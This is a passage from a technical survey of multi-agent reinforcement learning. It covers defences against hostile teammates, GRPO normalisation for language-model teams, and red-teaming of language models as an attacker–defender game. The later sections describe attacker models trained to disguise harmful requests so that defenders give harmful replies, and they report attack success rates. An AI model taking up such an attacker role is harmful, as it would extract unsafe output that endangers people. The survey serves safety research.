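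Each agent also has a network with memory that estimates which teammate is hostile and at what level, based on the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. The agent's policy takes this estimate as an extra input. During training, the network can learn from the hostile teammate's true identity and level, but afterwards it has to infer them.

Kazari and Dán measure robustness by Bayesian regret. For a given adversary, regret is the return the best team response would earn minus the return the team actually earns. Bayesian regret averages this difference over the types of adversary the team might face. Regret therefore doesn't penalise a team for losses that no response could prevent. Since the best response is unknown, they estimate it by training a team that knows which type of adversary it will face.

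They tested BATPAL in four environments. These are the win rates on a StarCraft map with five agents, under three attacks that none of the defences had met in training:

| Attack | Team that knows the type | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Minimises the team's reward | 75% | 72% | 35% | 0% |
| Also tries to avoid detection | 83% | 52% | 27% | 10% |
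| Tries harder to avoid detection | 90% | 71% | 56% | 38% |

BATPAL did much better than the other two methods under every attack. But compared with the team that knew the type, it lost another 3% of games under the first attack, 31% under the second and 19% under the third. Kazari and Dán describe its performance as close to "no-regret" in many cases, but here that description fits only its performance under the first attack.

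The BATPAL paper says that its method almost always beats rival defences under the attacks those defences were trained against, but its figures show this in seven of twelve comparisons.

The beliefs seem to matter, since BATPAL's win rate under the first attack fell from 72% to 33% without them. Surprisingly, giving the agents the true type during training was hardly better, at 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the type indicates how severe an attack is but not what the attacker does. Training against four fixed adversaries, instead of ones that adapted to the team, gave a win rate of 42%.

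BATPAL assumes that at most one agent is hostile and that its type stays the same throughout an episode. Two hostile agents could support each other's deception, but the tests don't cover this case.

### Training that teaches sabotage

When one member of a five-agent team turns hostile, the other four can still earn some reward and learn from it. With only two agents, a hostile partner may leave the other with nothing to learn.

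Suppose one agent in the matching game, the adversary, has a third action, "quit", which gives both agents a shared reward of −1 whatever its partner does. Ordinary adversarial training rewards the adversary for making its partner's score as low as possible, so it learns to quit, even though this lowers its own score too. The partner then earns −1 whether it plays A or B, so it has no reason to change its policy and becomes no more robust.

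Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* and illustrate it with a similar game. They require the adversary to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have. Quitting is never a best response, because the partner can only choose A or B, and against either the adversary earns at least 0 without quitting. Choosing B is allowed because it is the best response to a partner who chooses B.

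If the victim always chooses A, a rational adversary can choose B, and the victim then learns to choose B more often. The victim's best strategy against the worst rational partner is to choose A and B equally often, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5. But if its usual partner always chose A, the victim would have received 1 by always choosing A too, so robustness lowers its reward with that partner even without sabotage.

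Rational policy gradient enforces the rule with a third agent called a manipulator:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns to maximise its own reward.
2. The updated adversary plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator changes its policy so that the adversary's next learning step will lower the victim's reward.

In the matching game, the manipulator can choose B, which teaches the adversary to choose B as well. In the third step, as in LOLA, the manipulator accounts for how its behaviour affects another agent's learning. The manipulator is needed only during training.

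Lauffer and colleagues used this method to attack a victim in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together in a small kitchen. The victim scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but 4.6 when paired with the adversary, because it relied on both cooks moving clockwise and the adversary moved anticlockwise. This is a real weakness, since a cooperative partner might also move anticlockwise.

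They also trained victims in a game where two agents are rewarded for collecting coins of the same colour but can't see each other's position. The second attack in the table searches for partners that another agent plays well with but the victim doesn't.

| How the victim trained | Reward at the end of training | Rational attack that lowers reward | Rational attack that other agents can handle | Unrestricted attack |
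|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Training against the second kind of rational attack | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 |

Rational adversaries made training possible and protected victims from unfamiliar partners who still wanted to succeed, but not from a partner who wanted to fail (last column). Rational policy gradient and BATPAL therefore address different threats. A defence against real sabotage needs other agents who can make up for the saboteur, or a way for the victim to succeed alone.

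### Testing a defence

A tester should train new attackers after every change to a defence, and one failed attempt to beat a defence doesn't show that it works. In the nine rounds of Go training, the programs from rounds five, six and eight seemed fairly robust against the attackers trained to beat them. The final attacker beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

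Training results vary by chance, so both attacks and defences need several random seeds. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a certain weakness, one attacker misses it 80% of the time, all five of five attackers miss it 33% of the time, and all ten of ten miss it 11% of the time. The average result shows how hard the weakness is to find, but the best attacker gives a better idea of the defender's worst case.

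Testing a defence also requires different kinds of attack. In the coin game, the self-play victim scored 0.96 under one rational attack and 0.16 under the other. A tester who used only the first attack would have ranked self-play above both victims trained with rational adversaries.

The result also depends on how much computation the attacker can use. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure how much it takes to train a successful attacker and how much the victim benefits from extra search. They also ask whether a human would have avoided the victim's mistakes.

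Computing exact exploitability, in games where this is possible, shows whether a better attacker exists. Liu and colleagues could do this because Kuhn poker is tiny, but the software by Rudolph and colleagues does it for games with millions of information states. Testing PATROL and two-speed training on those games would show whether these methods are harder to exploit than ordinary PPO with a large enough entropy bonus.

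Finally, a test of a defence should include play without an attacker. In a food-collecting task, Kazari and Dán scaled the scores from 0 for the worst result in their comparison to 1 for the best. Without an attacker, BATPAL scored 1.00 and undefended MAPPO 0.97, but EIR-MAPPO scored 0.59. Under the attack that minimised the team's reward, EIR-MAPPO scored 0.15 and undefended MAPPO 0.24, so in this task EIR-MAPPO left the team worse off than no defence, with or without that attack.

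## Do language-model agents trained together have the same problems?

A language model fits the definition of an agent from the first section. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its policy gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers often treat a whole reply as one action instead. The reward usually comes only at the end of the reply, for instance when a program checks the answer to a maths problem.

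Language-model agents can form a team by taking different roles, such as proposing a solution and checking it. They may share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions, in which case every update changes all the agents at once. If each agent has its own weights, it learns from its own outputs while the others are also changing.

### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

PPO needs a critic to estimate advantages, and for a language model this is usually a second large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids that cost by comparing several answers to the same question. As Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, describe it, the model writes N answers, which earn rewards R₁ to R_N, and the advantage of answer i is

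Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁, …, R_N) / (standard deviation of R₁, …, R_N)

GRPO puts this number into PPO's clipped objective and usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

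The group's mean is the baseline. It includes the answer being evaluated, which a baseline strictly shouldn't do, but before the division this only multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/N.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it discourages a good step if the answer is wrong. In a team, it also gives the same advantage to every agent that contributed to an attempt. This is the credit-assignment problem described in the section on variance.

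### One average for different roles

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with using GRPO in teams. GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation across the whole group of attempts, but some agents work mainly on attempts that go well and others mainly on attempts that go badly.

Suppose a team that can call a search agent makes five attempts at a question, earning a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three attempts succeed without a search, one succeeds after a single search, and one fails after three searches. Across the five attempts, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. But only one of the search agent's four outputs belongs to a successful attempt, so across those outputs the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

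| Search agent's outputs | Reward | Advantage from the group's statistics | Advantage from its own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query in a successful attempt | 1 | +0.5 | +1.73 |
| Three queries in a failed attempt | 0 | −2 each | −0.58 each |
| Average squared advantage | | 3.06 | 1 |

Feng and colleagues show that the average squared gradient of agent k is roughly

(average of ‖∇ log π‖²) × (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

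where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are those of agent k. (The exact formula also has a covariance term, which they found to be small in most cases.) In the example, the last factor is 3.06. Their remedy is to calculate each agent's advantages from its own mean and standard deviation, which makes the factor exactly 1.

They tested this on a team of three agents that answers questions using a search engine. A verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If the team needs more, a search agent writes a query. Otherwise, an answer agent gives the final answer. The models came from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, and had 3 or 7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

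| Model size and weights | One agent, GRPO | Team, ordinary GRPO | Team, each agent's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, shared | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, separate | 32.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| 7 billion, shared | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion, separate | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

In the last row, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling its search agent. The size of that agent's gradient had risen to more than 80 and then become undefined. The team got 40.5% of questions right at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 58.3% under the remedy.

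Feng and colleagues report a 15.2% relative gain in average accuracy on search across all four rows. Without the failed run, the gain is about 5%. They found a similar gain of 5.6% in maths, where one agent solves problems and another checks the solutions. The remedy therefore seems to improve accuracy modestly in most cases and to prevent an occasional failed run. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so it's hard to say how often such failures would happen.

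### Is this variance or drift?

The formula describes variance, through the size of gradient samples within one update, and the mismatch would occur even if every other agent were frozen. Using the group's mean for the search agent, like giving the delivery robot a poor baseline, adds noise without changing the direction of the average gradient. Using the wrong standard deviation changes the size of the agent's steps.

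But this can't fully explain the failed run. In a group of N attempts, no reward can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the factor in the formula can't exceed N − 1. The search experiment used groups of five, which limits the factor to 4 and the typical gradient sample to twice its normal size. Feng and colleagues prove that gradients grow without limit if the factor does, but the factor can do so only if the group size does too.

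Something else must have made the gradients grow further. One possibility is that an oversized update damaged the search agent, and the verifier then learned to avoid that agent. If so, variance started the failure and non-stationarity continued it, because the verifier was responding reasonably to a teammate that had got worse. Training one agent at a time, with the other two frozen, would remove the non-stationarity and show whether the gradients still explode.

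The normalisation clearly affects accuracy. In the setting that failed, using each agent's own mean alone raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, using its own standard deviation alone raised it to 42.9%, and using both raised it to 43.8%. This method can adapt to changes in an agent's rewards because it recalculates the statistics for every group, but it doesn't stop the other agents from changing. Feng and colleagues also say that it doesn't solve credit assignment.

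It is less clear that separate weights are the cause. The only failed run had separate weights, but in maths the remedy improved the larger model's results by 4.5 percentage points when the agents shared weights, compared with 2.6 when they had separate weights.

### Taking turns

Another way to limit drift is to train one agent at a time. In *Agent0*, Xia and colleagues start two agents from the same model. One sets problems and the other solves them using a code interpreter. The solver is frozen while the problem-setter learns, and then the problem-setter is frozen while the solver learns. Each stage is therefore a single-agent learning problem, although that problem changes from one stage to the next.

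The problem-setter gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers to a problem match its most common answer, a sign that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then learns to give the most common answer, because it has no correct answer to learn from. If most of its answers are wrong in the same way, training reinforces the mistake, so Xia and colleagues make the update smaller when the answers disagree.

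On a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the average maths score from 49.2 to 58.2, but giving the untrained model the same code tool had already raised it to 53.2. The scores don't show how much taking turns helped, because that would require a comparison with training both agents at once.

### Attacking a frozen model

Developers red-team language models by trying to make them produce harmful replies, so that they can fix the weaknesses they find. They can train another language model to act as the attacker. If the target is frozen, the attacker faces a single-agent problem and can use PPO, as the robot attackers did against their frozen victims.

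Such attackers tend to repeat themselves. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier attacker that built 78% of its prompts around two themes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the defender was also learning, no tactic made up more than 30%.

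As in the robot contests, an attacker facing a fixed opponent never needs to randomise, so once it finds an attack that works, it has no reason to look for others. This is a problem for a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible.

### Red-teaming as a game

Ma and colleagues model red-teaming on two levels. They treat writing a sentence as an MDP in which each token is an action, and the conversation as a zero-sum extensive-form game between attacker and defender in which each sentence is a move. A reward model trained on human judgements scores how harmful the defender's replies are.

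Their method is a form of double oracle (see the section on competition) in which the policies on each side's list are language models. In each round, they use PPO to train a new attacker against an equilibrium mixture of the existing defenders, with an extra reward for attacks that differ in meaning from those of earlier attackers. They then train a new defender in the same way.

Training attackers and defenders together reportedly produced stronger attackers and safer defenders than training one side alone. Training on longer conversations also reportedly reduced the loss of ordinary ability.

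They also give a convergence result, which assumes that PPO finds nearly best responses and that the extra reward shrinks to zero over time. PPO is not guaranteed to meet the first condition when it trains a language model. They measure progress by exploitability, but they can count only the attacks that their own training finds, so their estimate is a lower bound.

### Training both sides at once

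Liu and colleagues use a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender, without changing what it asks for. Each side reasons privately before it writes. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the defender refused.

The defender earns reward for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless requests. The attacker gets the opposite reward. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.

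Since the two roles have opposite rewards, averaging their rewards together would cause a similar problem to the one in the search team. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the defender wins 90% of the time. The average over both roles is 0, so every defender win gets an advantage of +1, and training reinforces almost everything the defender does. If each role's rewards are instead normalised by that role's own mean and standard deviation, a defender win gets +0.33 and a loss gets −3, so each loss has nine times the weight of a win. Liu and colleagues normalise each role separately and say that this was critical to training one model in both roles.

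Their main comparison is with a defender trained by the same method on fixed prompts. Both also practised ordinary conversation during training. These are the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests, first test | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests, second test | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
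| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Conversations judged better than a reference model's | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |
| Prompts with exact instructions followed | 80.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |
| Knowledge test | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Self-play made this model safer than training on fixed prompts did, with little effect on its knowledge or conversation. But both kinds of training made it worse at following exact instructions. Without the conversation practice, self-play reduced the share of conversations judged better to 21.0%.

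Self-play's advantage over fixed prompts varies between models. Across nine measures of how the models handle harmful requests, self-play did better on eight for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and on seven for the 14-billion-parameter one. It did better on only three for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on only two for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although most of the differences were small. The Llama model's conversation score also fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-play produces more robust defenders, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others.

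They also tested the finished models with three automated attack methods that adapt to the target. On the largest model, two of these methods succeeded about 40% to 50% less often than before training. The third spreads its attack over several turns, while the training game had only one. Its success rate fell from 76% to 66%, a difference of five out of 50 test cases. These tests didn't include the defender trained on fixed prompts, so they don't show whether self-play protects better against new attackers.

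### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their idealised game, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model. Suppose an unsafe reply is worth −1 to the defender and a refusal 0. If some prompt always led to an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would score −1 each time. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the pair couldn't be in equilibrium.

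This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a prompt, but language models usually choose their replies partly at random. Suppose there are two prompts. The best safe reply to the first is a refusal, worth 0 to the defender, and the best safe reply to the second is a helpful answer, worth 1. A harmful reply is worth −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender always refuses. If the defender received the second prompt, it would reply harmfully 40% of the time, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker would do worse by switching to the second prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving a reply it never has to give. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender is unsafe on the second prompt.

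*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the example, the defender would always have to give the helpful safe reply to the second prompt. The stricter concept guarantees safety even with random replies, as long as every prompt has at least one safe reply and the reward model is right about which replies are safe.

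Neither definition implies that training will reach such an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say so about their theorem. The stricter definition also depends on prompts that the attacker rarely sends, so the defender gets little practice with them during training.

### How far the comparison with earlier agents goes

Language-model agents have the same basic problems as the agents in earlier sections, but four differences affect how serious these problems are.

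First, language models start out already trained. A robot that starts with random movements has no skills to lose, but a language model can become worse at following instructions as it becomes safer. The penalty for moving away from the original model helps limit this loss. It also resembles the use of a reference policy to stop competing agents from circling an equilibrium. However, Liu and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so the steady progress in their runs doesn't rule out cycling in longer ones.

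The teams are also small, with only two or three agents. Kuba and colleagues proved a limit on the extra variance from teammates, and that limit grows with the number of other agents. In the search team, the trouble came from differences between roles. Feng and colleagues expect it to get worse with more specialised agents, but they didn't test teams of more than three. Group size may also matter for attacks, since tests in 2024 found that attacks designed for a single language-model agent were less effective in larger groups and in groups where each agent communicated with only a few others.

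Episodes have few turns, at most four in the search task and a single exchange in the self-play game, but one reply can contain hundreds of tokens. Liu and colleagues clip the probability ratio of each token separately, while the ratio for the whole reply is the product of these. Small changes in the probabilities of many tokens can therefore add up to a large change in the probability of the whole reply, just as they can across teammates when each teammate's ratio is clipped separately.

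The largest difference is the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. COMA's baseline averages over every action an agent could have taken, which is impossible here, so GRPO compares a few sampled answers instead. Ma and colleagues rejected counterfactual regret minimisation because it would have to search the whole vocabulary at every token. Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a language model either, so developers can measure its safety only against the attacks they have found.
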